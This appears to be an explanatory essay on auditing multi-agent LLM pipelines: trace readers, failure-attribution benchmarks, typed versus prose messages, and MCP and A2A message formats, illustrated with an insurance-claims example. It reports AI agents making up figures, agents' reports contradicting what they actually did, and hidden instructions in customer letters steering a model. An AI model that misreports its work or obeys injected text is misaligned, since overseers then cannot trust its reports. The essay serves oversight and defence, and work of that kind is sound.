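The log covers actions better than results. It can show that the intake component called a pricing tool, but not that the price was right. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* extracted 20,641 claims from agents' reports. Of these, 62.7% were about actions and 32.0% were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". The paper notes that readers most need to check the outcome claims, and that an action log is least able to confirm them. To check such claims, somebody has to inspect the result itself. *AgentSWE*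 did this for agents that other agents had modified, comparing each agent's claims with the state it left behind and the files it produced. It found at least one contradiction in 13 of 33 runs.

Software could copy the number of opened pages from the log, but the insurer might still ask the model for the number and keep both answers. If the intake component misreports the number in 8 claims out of 100, the insurer has a reason to doubt its "reason" field too, which can't be checked against a log. Correct numbers in every claim would give the insurer less reason to trust that field than errors would give to doubt it, because the model may report simple counts accurately and still make up its reasons.

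## How can faults be found across thousands of runs?

An auditor who suspects one payment can read the trace behind it. Suppose instead that no customer has complained, and the insurer wants to know whether its pipeline ever pays guessed amounts. The pipeline handles 100,000 claims a year, and in one claim out of 1,000 the intake component makes up a total that isn't in the papers, which produces 100 faulty claims a year.

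### Reading a sample

The simplest audit is to read some runs at random. If one run in 1,000 has the fault, the chance that n random runs all lack it is 0.999ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of meeting at least one case has to bring that number down to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The auditor must therefore read 2,995 runs, which will contain three cases on average. People spent an average of 110 minutes marking the errors in each agent trace for TRAIL, a test of automated diagnosis, according to Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL*. At that pace, reading the 2,995 runs would take about 5,500 hours, or three years of full-time work.

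The insurer's runs are far shorter, but if the intake message doesn't mention a guess, the auditor has to open the customer's letter and the scans as well to find it. At three minutes a claim, that takes 150 hours. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises the fault every time. An auditor who misses half the cases needs to check 5,990 runs.

A small sample can be too reassuring. If the auditor reads 100 claims, the chance of finding at least one case is 9.5%. If all 100 look fine, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault affects fewer than about 3% of claims, which could still mean nearly 3,000 a year.

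Sampling works much better for common faults. If a fault occurs in one run in 20, a sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including it. A few dozen runs are worth reading before anyone designs a query, because they show what usually goes wrong.

### Querying typed fields

If the traces are typed, the insurer can load them into a database and look for claims it paid on papers that the intake component had marked as incomplete:

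```
SELECT claim_number, amount
FROM claims
WHERE documents_complete = 'no' AND paid = 'yes'
```

The database checks all 100,000 claims in seconds and returns every match, however rare the fault is. The auditor reads only those matches.

But the list won't include a claim if the intake component overlooked the missing page and wrote "yes". The query also can't find guessed amounts, because the three-field schema has no field for them. A query finds a fault only if somebody foresaw it and gave it a field, and the component filled in that field correctly.

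Typed records can sometimes expose a fault that nobody foresaw. Suppose the intake model often writes a typical price when the total is missing. The amount 1800 might then appear in 60 claims, while 1790 and 1810 appear in two or three each. Somebody who plotted the amounts would see the spike and could open a few of those claims to find out why. This works only if the guesses cluster, which they may not.

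Searching prose is less dependable. A search for "guess" misses "estimate", "typical price" and "roughly", and it can't find a warning that the intake component never wrote. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system in which model agents diagnose a whole collection of traces, has a workaround for missing text. Its instructions tell the searching agent to imagine what an agent would have written if it had taken the expected step, search for that, and compare the runs that match with the runs that don't. The insurer could search for phrases such as "total on page 2" and check the claims that contain none. The instructions also suggest forming hypotheses from samples of 50 to 200 traces. A random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, so finding rare faults depends mostly on search.

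### Letting a model read the prose

Defenders of free text can reply that a language model can now read all 100,000 runs. Such a model, called an automated trace reader, takes the stored record of a run and reports whether something went wrong, which component caused it, at which step, and what kind of error it was. Most research tests only the diagnosis, using runs already known to have failed. The insurer's problem is harder because it doesn't know which runs failed.

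*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. A model can read a log all at once, go through it one step at a time, or decide which half contains the mistake and keep halving. The best method in that first paper named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time, but later methods have scored higher.

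Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that a later method from 2025 found the exact step in 51.6% of the failures of automatically generated teams, while their own method found it in 55.2%. Their method first has a model turn the log into a graph. The model groups the steps into actions, notes what each action received and produced, and draws a link wherever a later action reused something faulty from an earlier one. A second model then works backwards from a suspicious action, checking the original log before blaming an earlier one. For the kitchen floor, it might go from the payment of 1,240 to the assessor's calculation and then to the intake component's 1,800.

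| Claude Opus 5 on Who&When | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated teams, raw log read at once | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Automatically generated teams, graph | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Hand-built teams, raw log read at once | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Hand-built teams, graph | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Better models explain much of the improvement over the first paper's scores, since Opus 5 does fairly well on the raw log. On the generated teams, the graph raised the number of faulty steps identified exactly from 58 to 69 out of 125. The hand-built teams are still much harder, and the best method misidentifies the faulty step more than two-thirds of the time.

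Some of the score may come from patterns in where mistakes usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared readers with rules that ignore the run. On the generated teams, a rule that always names the first step was right 15.9% of the time, about as often as some published methods, though the best methods clearly beat it. On several sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time, and none of the readers tested beat it. One came close on one set (85% against 88%), but only after the researchers told it how such runs were labelled.

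Picking the last step does so well because many of those agents gave up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run against a fresh database to find the earliest action that made the task impossible, but found one in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, the label by convention marks the point where the agent stopped. The insurer's fault may be equally hard to place, because if the intake component never indicates that the amount is a guess, no single step contains the omission.

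People disagree about this too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, had graduate students find the cause of 1,140 failures in runs averaging 156 steps, about seven times as long as those in Who&When. They also tested six automated methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Long failed runs | Right role | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 26.2% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
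| Best method | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |
| Agreement between two people | 66.1% | 40.3% | 50.3% |

The best method first summarises sections of the log and picks out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and the instructions that led to them, to check whether the error started there or came from an earlier agent. The 51.1% score is only modestly above the 40.3% that always naming the most common role in each set of tasks would achieve. Stronger models would probably do better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The human figures aren't quite comparable with the models', because the models' answers are scored against final labels that experts settled afterwards. Still, 38.1% of pairs of people placed the cause more than 20 steps apart, so the correct step is uncertain in many runs.

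In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip read a nightly price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate error in the food and activity budget but left the wrong lodging total unchanged. If the record had separate fields for the price and its unit, a program could have multiplied the price by the number of nights.

### Smaller pieces

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an auditor's work because it includes successful runs as well as failures, and the task is to find every error in a run. It has 841 marked errors in 148 traces of agents that search the web or repair software. The traces average more than 200,000 tokens, and some are too long for a model to take in. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for finding errors and naming their kind.

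Madvil, Dym and colleagues raised that score by judging each step separately (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). A model grades every model call and tool call on a few questions, such as whether the output follows the instructions. Separate checks cover the whole run, because some errors, such as pointless repetition, don't appear in any single step.

| GPT-5.4 on TRAIL: flagged errors right in both place and kind | Web research | Software repair |
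|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole trace at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Judges each step, then the whole run | 61.6% | 63.8% |

In one trace, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Both the step-by-step checks and the checks on the whole run caught this. The step-by-step checks also caught a badly formed tool call, and the whole-run checks also caught the poor search and the repeated failures.

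The gain is large, but the score is based only on how many of the flagged errors were real, so a system that missed most errors could still score well. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, a company that evaluates AI systems. Their system also needed another model call to translate its verdicts into TRAIL's categories, and a more lenient translation would have raised the score.

To count how often each kind of fault occurs, a reader also has to sort faults consistently. MAST, a widely used list from 2025, describes 14 kinds of failure found in 200 traces of multi-agent systems. One of them is withholding information from another agent, which covers the intake component's unmentioned guess. The MAST paper also used a language model to apply the list to whole traces, so that people didn't have to label each one by hand.

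This kind of labelling isn't reliable for every list of faults. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked off-the-shelf models to label whole debates between agents using the paper's categories. The models sometimes recognised broad kinds of failure but did badly on specific ones, especially when they had to work out whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three model judges sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed, even though all three were given the same final response and correct answer. If an insurer changes its judge between January and June, a rise in one kind of fault may therefore be due to the new judge.

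*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the trace against them. On 424 customer-service traces, it found broken rules that a check of the final result had missed. If the insurer's instructions prohibit the intake component from estimating an amount, AgentPex could look for violations of that rule. Like a query, it works only if someone has written the rule down.

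### Two thousand flags

Suppose the insurer's reader is good. It flags 80% of the claims with guessed amounts and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. From 100,000 claims, the clerks receive 80 real cases and 1,998 false alarms, or 2,078 flags in all. About 25 of every 26 flagged claims are fine. The false-alarm rate matters enormously when faults are rare:

| Good runs wrongly flagged | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
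|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector's flags were less reliable when failures were rarer. When they set it to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of the runs it flagged had failed if 5% of all runs failed, but only 6% had if 1% failed. Both figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures. They conclude that people should use such a detector to choose which runs to review first, not to replace the review.

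The flags are still useful. A random sample of 2,078 claims would contain about two cases, while the 2,078 flagged claims contain 80, so clerks who read flagged claims find nearly 40 times as many cases per hour. Reading all of them at three minutes each takes 104 hours. The clerks also need a way to stay alert after two dozen false alarms in a row.

Flags would be less reliable at a realistic error rate than they are on TRAIL. People found an error in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 steps, or 29%. On web research, 82% of the steps that Madvil and colleagues' system flagged contained an error. If about 29% of the steps in those traces are faulty too, the system was roughly 11 times as likely to flag a faulty step as a sound one. If it were equally good at telling them apart in a pipeline where one step in 1,000 is faulty, only about one flag in 90 would be correct.

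A model's verdict can also be a poor guide to which runs to check. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each customer-service run had succeeded, and it labelled 99% of them failures. Ranking the runs by its confidence was no better than chance. Success depended on what the agent had left in the airline's or shop's database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one. The model was small, but Naagarajan and Streif cite another study in which no combination of five judges and five prompts did well either.

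Their own detector records the agent's internal numbers at each step and measures how far they are from those of successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it scored the failed one as more unusual 79% of the time. A similar comparison based on the text did so 55% of the time. The text method had reached 81% in an earlier set of runs, in which a different model played the customer. An insurer's text-based detector could lose accuracy in the same way if customers started writing their letters with a new chatbot. The internal numbers aren't available to a company that buys its model as a service. They were also less useful for failures in which no tool had reported an error, where the figure was 62%.

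A second reader could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 64 of the 80 real cases and only 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. But two models that read the same misleading message may well make the same mistake, so the actual gain would be smaller.

The second reader will probably do better if it can look beyond the trace. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared models that only read text with models that could also look at files, or run code and tests, when deciding why an agent had failed. The best version, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, scored 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, which is close to the agreement between people. Access didn't help every model. Weaker ones tended to attribute failures to the task and wrote plausible defences of the agent. For the insurer, full access would mean opening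 the scans and looking for 1,800 on the invoice.

The insurer also needs to know its reader's error rates, which are hard to measure when real cases are rare. *Who&When Pro* replays the opening of a successful run exactly and then introduces a fault, a method that produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. The insurer could similarly change the amount in 200 stored runs so that it no longer matched the invoice. If the reader flagged 160 of them, its detection rate would be 80%, give or take about 5.5 points. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the detection rate for real faults could be lower.

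Timing limits what all these readers can do. *CatchBench* (2026) separates catching a failure during a run from finding it afterwards, and places Who&When Pro among the after-the-fact tests. A nightly reader flags the kitchen-floor claim after the customer already has the money, while a rule on a typed field can stop the payment.

### Typed records with prose inside

Most tracing systems combine typed and free-text messages. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, stores a run as a tree of spans, each covering one piece of work, such as a model call or a tool call. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for fields such as operation type, model and token count, so a company that uses several agent frameworks can run one query across all of them. Prompts and replies are stored as text in separate fields.

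The insurer can use the typed part to select certain runs, such as those in which the intake component called no document tool, and have a model read only those. Some typed fields are poor clues to failure, though. For example, Naagarajan and Streif found that failed airline runs were usually longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter.

Structure also helps when a model reads the log. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the log's wording. Exact-step accuracy on the generated teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points and named the right agent slightly less often than before. Madvil and colleagues' method relies on the same structure, using spans to decide where to cut the trace. Deshpande and colleagues reported that models have trouble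 reading structured traces, but they gave 2025 models the whole file, including the brackets, so the results are compatible.

A typed record is no use if it leaves out the text that matters. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend that tracing software omit prompts and replies by default, partly because they can contain personal data. An insurer that never changes the setting will have exact timings and token counts for the kitchen-floor claim but no text about a missing page. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which tests whether a trace contains enough information to distinguish where a failure began from where it first became visible, cites gains of up to 76.5% in diagnosis when readers receive full traces, including each agent's inputs, instead of only the agents' outputs.

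Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, go further and make the whole exchange replayable. Their system searches for signals that predict share prices. Some agents propose signals, others evaluate them, and each round of feedback is slow. Every message between agents is a record with three parts:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Who sent the message, who may receive it, and which round it belongs to |
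| Body | The original content, which can be plain text |
| Provenance | Whether the message belongs to the settled history or to a trial that the system may discard |

A model forecasts the feedback several rounds ahead, and the system tries it with the real agents. If the results pass a series of checks, the system keeps them and skips the rounds in between. Otherwise, it returns to the exact state before the trial. Each message has a single receiver, and the format prevents the forecast from reaching the agents that evaluate the results, because they might learn to agree with it.

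Li and colleagues also gave the forecasting model the same information as free text, and they report that its forecasts were just as accurate. Typed records made it possible to check each entry, control who sees it and restore an earlier state. The researchers describe this as a property of the design that they haven't stress-tested, and their results on share prices come from a single run.

With replay, an auditor could step through a claim and see exactly what the assessor received at each point. The insurer could also change one message and rerun the rest, though it would need to do this several times because a model's answers vary.

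### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risky situations and monitor how the systems work. Both the company that supplies the system and the one that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify whether logs should be typed or in prose. It sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.

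The Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output correctly, and overriding or stopping it. They should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, a tendency that can affect a clerk working through 2,078 flags as much as one reading a well-written explanation. A log can satisfy the record-keeping duty but help little with oversight if nobody can find the relevant entry.

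As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company planning its logs should check the dates in the version now in force. The insurer's claims pipeline may fall outside these duties, because the Act's list includes insurance only for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health cover.

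## Can one interface serve both machines and people?

The insurer wants its software to stop bad payments and its clerks to understand the ones that go through. It could pair a typed record with readable text, but then the clerk reads one version of the claim while the payments component acts on the other, and the two can differ. If the record has an amount of 1800 and the text gives 1,300, a clerk who approves the payment based on the text approves the wrong amount.

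Here are four ways to do it for the kitchen-floor claim, whose record contains water, 1800 and "documents_complete: no":

| Design | What the clerk reads | What software checks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, plus text from a fixed template | "Water claim. Amount: 1,800. Papers: incomplete." | The record and every sentence the template can produce | The text lacks whatever the record lacks |
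| Record, plus text that a model writes from it | "The customer's invoice shows 1,800 for water damage, but some papers are missing." | The record and, roughly, whether the text matches it | The model adds a claim that is in no field |
| Record, plus a separate note by the intake component | "The total is on the missing page, so 1,800 is a guess." | Only the record | The note contradicts the fields |
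| One semi-formal language with several views | An English version of the pipeline's plan | The plan's structure | The English hides a difference that the formal version contains |

### Text from a template

A template is a sentence with gaps that ordinary code fills from the message's fields. The intake schema permits only 30,006 messages, so a program can generate every possible sentence in seconds and check whether any two are the same. If they all differ, the template loses no information, because software can recover the exact record from any sentence.

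That test wouldn't catch the mistake if a programmer swapped "complete" and "incomplete", because the sentences would still all differ. Someone has to read six of them to check all the wording, one for each combination of the three categories and the two answers about the papers.

The test does catch an outdated template. Suppose the insurer adds a field called amount_source, with the values "invoice" and "estimate", and nobody updates the template. Every sentence then appears twice, once for each value, and the program reports the duplicates.

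Wording can also introduce errors. "The invoice total is 1,800" is a natural sentence to write for a field called amount, but it would be false for this claim. "Amount: 1,800" is duller but adds nothing to what the field contains.

The insurer doesn't need to send this text. When a clerk opens the claim, the software that displays the trace can run the template on the record that the assessor received. Because only one version is stored, the clerk can misread the claim only if the template is badly written.

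Datalayer's *Results* describes a server that agents use to work with Jupyter notebooks. Its tools used to return prose or text tables, and an agent that needed one column had to split the text at the tabs. If the columns moved, the agent read the wrong one without an error. The server now builds a record from the tool's output before it produces the text, validates the record against a schema on every call, and always sends both. One field counts the images in the result so that software can detect if one is lost in transit. The validation covers only the record, so a builder would need a separate test to confirm that the text agrees with it.

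### Text from a model

A model can write a better sentence than a template, but it can also make things up. In the table, it attributed an amount of unknown origin to the invoice.

The usual remedy is to have a second model read the sentence, without seeing the record, and fill in the schema. A program then compares the two records field by field. If the sentence had given 1,300, the records would not match and the software could discard the text.

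But the sentence in the table would pass, because the second model would return water, 1800 and "no", a perfect match. No field covers the false claim about the invoice, so the comparison can't detect it. Translating back catches changes and omissions in what the fields cover but misses additions, which are probably a common mistake for a model trying to write a fluent explanation.

False alarms matter less here than in an audit, because the software can fall back on the template. Suppose the writing model gets a field wrong in 1% of 100,000 claims, and the comparison catches 95% of those errors but wrongly rejects 3% of the good sentences. Then the comparison stops 950 bad sentences, and 50 reach a clerk. Another 2,970 claims get a dull sentence instead of a fluent one, which does little harm.

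The comparison is much more reliable when ordinary software can do it. PolicySummarizer, the tool for access rules, could compare its two versions this way because each described a set of files. Most messages about insurance claims don't correspond to anything so exact.

The insurer could also use the two-step method, in which the model writes prose first and then converts it into a record. But the payments component would then act on a bare 1800 in the converted copy, while the clerk reads the more accurate original.

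### A separate note

The intake component can mention the guess in a note alongside its record, even if the record has no field for it, but software can check little about the note besides its length.

A common remedy when two versions disagree is to declare one authoritative, as contracts in two languages often do. The insurer could decide that the fields prevail. The software would then pay on the basis of 1800, but the fields could still be wrong. In the kitchen-floor claim, the note is more informative than the fields, and the software would ignore it. I expect a better rule would let the fields govern the payment but stop it whenever somebody notices a conflict, though somebody would still have to read the prose to notice one.

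Who receives the note matters even more. If the assessor receives it, the note can warn it about the guess, but it can also carry words from the customer's letter, so the narrow fields no longer protect against hidden instructions. If only people receive it, that protection remains, but the note doesn't show what information the assessor acted on. An auditor who finds "1,800 is a guess" in the trace might assume that the assessor had received this warning, when it had received only the number.

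One extra yes-or-no field can help with this problem. The intake component sets has_note to "yes" whenever it writes a note, and the insurer holds those claims until a clerk has read the note and entered a decision in typed fields. The schema then allows 60,012 possible messages, so each still carries less than 16 bits. The note now affects the payment by a known route, the clerk's decision. A hostile letter could still produce a misleading note, but the note would have to fool the clerk to change the payment. The design fails if the model writes a note on every claim, because clerks would probably stop reading the notes carefully.

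Putting the prose in a field of the record doesn't guarantee that it agrees with the other fields either. In Bai and Shi's example JSON message, one field holds the sentence "Both individuals are American, so they share the same nationality" and another holds the proposed answer, "yes". A schema would still accept the message if the answer were "no".

### One plan, several views

Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, propose a language between English and code for writing a pipeline's plan. It describes the steps of the pipeline, so it determines which messages exist and who receives them. Each step names an output, an operation and its inputs:

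```
<- amount owed
    <= work out what the insurer owes
    <- claim amount
    <- policy excess
```

The component that carries out this step receives only the claim amount and the policy excess, so it can't see the customer's letter. The software gives every step a number, such as 1.2.3, and stores every intermediate result. An auditor can therefore look up exactly what the assessor received, which a note addressed only to clerks can't show.

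The same plan exists in several versions:

| Version | Who it is for | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Authors | Short lines of near-English, as above |
| Formal | The software that runs the plan | The same steps with types, input order and step numbers |
| Natural | Reviewers who don't read code | English that the compiler generates from the formal version |
| Hybrid | Developers | The formal and natural versions together |

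One of Guan and colleagues' own examples seems to contradict their claim that no information is lost between versions. NormCode can group inputs either with a label on each item or as a flat list that doesn't keep each item's source. The natural version of a flat list reads "collecting the following steps together", which would describe a labelled group just as well. If the insurer's plan grouped the amounts from a plumber's invoice and a floor fitter's, a reviewer couldn't tell from that phrase whether the amounts would reach the assessor labelled by source. The hybrid version shows the difference, but only to readers who know the symbols.

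The compiler checks that the plan parses, that the step numbers are consistent and that every input has a declared type. It doesn't check whether the plan achieves its purpose, so a step as vague as "work out what the insurer owes" would compile. Guan and colleagues write that compilation "validates structure, not intent", and that the most fragile stage is the one where a model turns an ordinary instruction into a draft plan. Errors are therefore most likely in the part that a reviewer has to judge from the English.

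The evidence for NormCode is limited so far. A plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits with perfect accuracy, but ordinary Python code did the arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about models that pass messages. NormCode's own compiler also ran as a plan of about 50 steps. Both runs show that the language works as software. The paper leaves it to future user studies to test whether lawyers or clinicians understand the English view better than code. NormCode is also longer than Python, with a ten-line Python workflow taking about 30 lines.

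### Health records and company accounts

Hospitals faced the same problem before language models. HL7, a body that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes FHIR, a format in which a record such as a prescription has coded fields and can include a short readable narrative. Every narrative must have a status code that describes its relationship to the fields:

| Status | Where the narrative comes from | Equivalent for the insurer |
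|---|---|---|
| generated | Entirely from the standard fields | Text from a template |
| extensions | From the standard fields and fields that an implementer added | The same, with the insurer's own extra fields |
| additional | It may contain information that is in no field | A separate note |
| empty | There is no real narrative | The record alone |

The code tells a reader whether the text may contain something extra, but the sender sets it and can get it wrong. If software has the template, it can check a "generated" code by producing the text again and comparing the two. An "additional" code shows that there may be more information but not what it is, so a person has to read the text.

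HL7 also lets the narrative leave out some of the data, but it must be "clinically safe" to read the narrative alone. An insurer could similarly require the text to include enough that a clerk who reads nothing else never approves a payment that the full record would have ruled out. "Water claim, 1,800" fails this test because it doesn't mention that the papers are incomplete. A program can't apply the test in general, since what is safe to omit depends on the decision the clerk has to make.

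HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* (2026) defines an optional link between a passage of the narrative and the data item it came from. If "1,800" in a note were linked to the amount field, a program could check that the two agree, but the words "is a guess" would still have no field to link to.

Inline XBRL, a format for company accounts, lets people and software read the same copy of each figure. A company publishes its accounts as a web page, and invisible tags record what each figure measures, for which period and in which currency. Under earlier American rules, companies filed the readable accounts and the tagged data separately, so the two could differ. Many listed companies in the United States and the European Union now file their accounts in inline XBRL.

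The insurer could write its message in the same style, with tags in square brackets that the clerk's screen hides:

> The customer is claiming for [category: water] damage to a kitchen floor after a pipe burst. The invoice is missing a page. The amount, [amount: 1,800], is a guess.

The 1,800 that the clerk reads is now the same 1,800 that the payments component receives. But the tags can contain mistakes. Accounts often show figures in thousands, so a page might show 1,240 with a setting in the tag that makes software multiply it by 1,000. If the company omits the setting, the program records 1,240, while a person who has read the column heading understands 1.24 million. The format also allows values that don't appear on the page. And the program still doesn't receive "is a guess", because those words have no tag.

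### What agent protocols send

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, defines two fields for the data in a tool's result. The content field holds text, images or files, and the structuredContent field holds a record. If the tool declares a schema for its output, the server must send a record that fits the schema, and the client (the program that connects the model to the tool) should validate it.

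Under the specification, a server that sends a record should also send the same JSON as text to support older clients. But in one of the specification's own examples, the text is a sentence giving two users' names and email addresses, while the record also includes their identifiers. The specification has no rule for which takes precedence if the text and the record conflict.

It also leaves open which half the model sees. *What MCP clients actually do with tool results*, a survey from June 2026, examined the source code of 18 open-source projects, one of which it counted twice because its Python and .NET versions behave differently:

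| What the model receives when a result has both halves | Clients |
|---|---|
| Only the text | 10 |
| Only the record | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

In the ten text-only clients, a validator can approve a record that the model never reads, while in the four record-only clients, a person can read text that the model never saw. The survey advises servers to put a short summary in the text and most of the data in the record. This saves tokens, but it gives models in different clients different information. Its companion, *Structured Content vs Content*, found that 18 of 22 popular servers sent only text, three sent both halves, and one declared a schema in its code but never sent a record.

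In August 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that it sometimes showed people data that it didn't pass to the model. The report, *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, describes a test server that put one random marker in a result's text and a different one in its record. A model can't repeat a marker it hasn't received. Across five runs and three models, the models repeated the text's marker whenever there was one and never repeated the record's. When the result had only a record, Cursor showed all of it on screen but passed nothing to the model, so anybody looking at the screen would have thought the model had the data. Cursor's staff confirmed that they hadn't intended this. The same test on two Claude apps and ChatGPT's desktop app found that all three pass the record to the model and give it priority over the text.

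The insurer can use this test too. By putting one marker in the record and another in the note, it can find out which of the two reaches the assessor, but not how the assessor uses it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, divides each message into parts. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, says a part can contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Each part holds exactly one of these, as Instaclustr, a software hosting company, explains, but one message can mix several parts. The insurer could therefore send its three fields in one part and a note in another. The basic format of a part has no way to mark the two as versions of the same claim or to show which one the receiver should trust. Parts can carry metadata, so two companies could agree on a status code like FHIR's, but they would have to design it themselves.

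### Choosing for one boundary

A builder doesn't need one answer for a whole pipeline. The following questions settle most of the choice at a single boundary between two components:

1. **Who reads the message?** If only software reads it, send a record. If people may read it later, store the record and let the trace viewer produce text from a template. If a model reads it, test which half the model actually receives.
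2. **Does the message trigger an action?** If it moves money, sends an email or deletes something, put every value that the action depends on in a typed field. Keep free text that may contain an outsider's words away from the component that acts. If the message only informs, prose with a few typed fields for searching is usually enough.
3. **How predictable is the content?** Take 100 past cases, fill in the schema for each, and count those with something left over that would change the decision. If there are 3, a note with a flag will do. At 100,000 claims a year, that means about 3,000 notes, or 150 hours of reading at three minutes each. If there are 40, clerks would need 2,000 hours, so the schema needs more fields. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure, and 3 cases could reflect a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 8%.
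4. **How strong are the models?** Judge by the weaker of the sender and the receiver. A weak model needs a small schema and room to reason before it fills in the fields, and it shouldn't write the text that clerks read. A strong model can write that text if software compares it with the record and falls back on the template.

When the answers conflict, the action should decide. If a message triggers a payment but its content is unpredictable, a person should stand between the two components. For the insurer, the questions lead to different interfaces at different boundaries:

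| Boundary | What matters most | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Intake component to assessor | An outsider wrote the letter, and a payment follows | A record with amount_source and has_note fields, an "unknown" option for the amount, and notes that go only to clerks |
| Assessor to payments component | The message moves money, and its content is predictable | A record alone, with template text in the trace viewer |
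| Assessor to a clerk, about an odd claim | A person reads it and decides what happens | Prose, with the claim number in a typed field |

The insurer should also read the notes every few months. If 40 of them report a missing invoice page, the schema needs a field for missing pages, and the intake component can stop writing that note.
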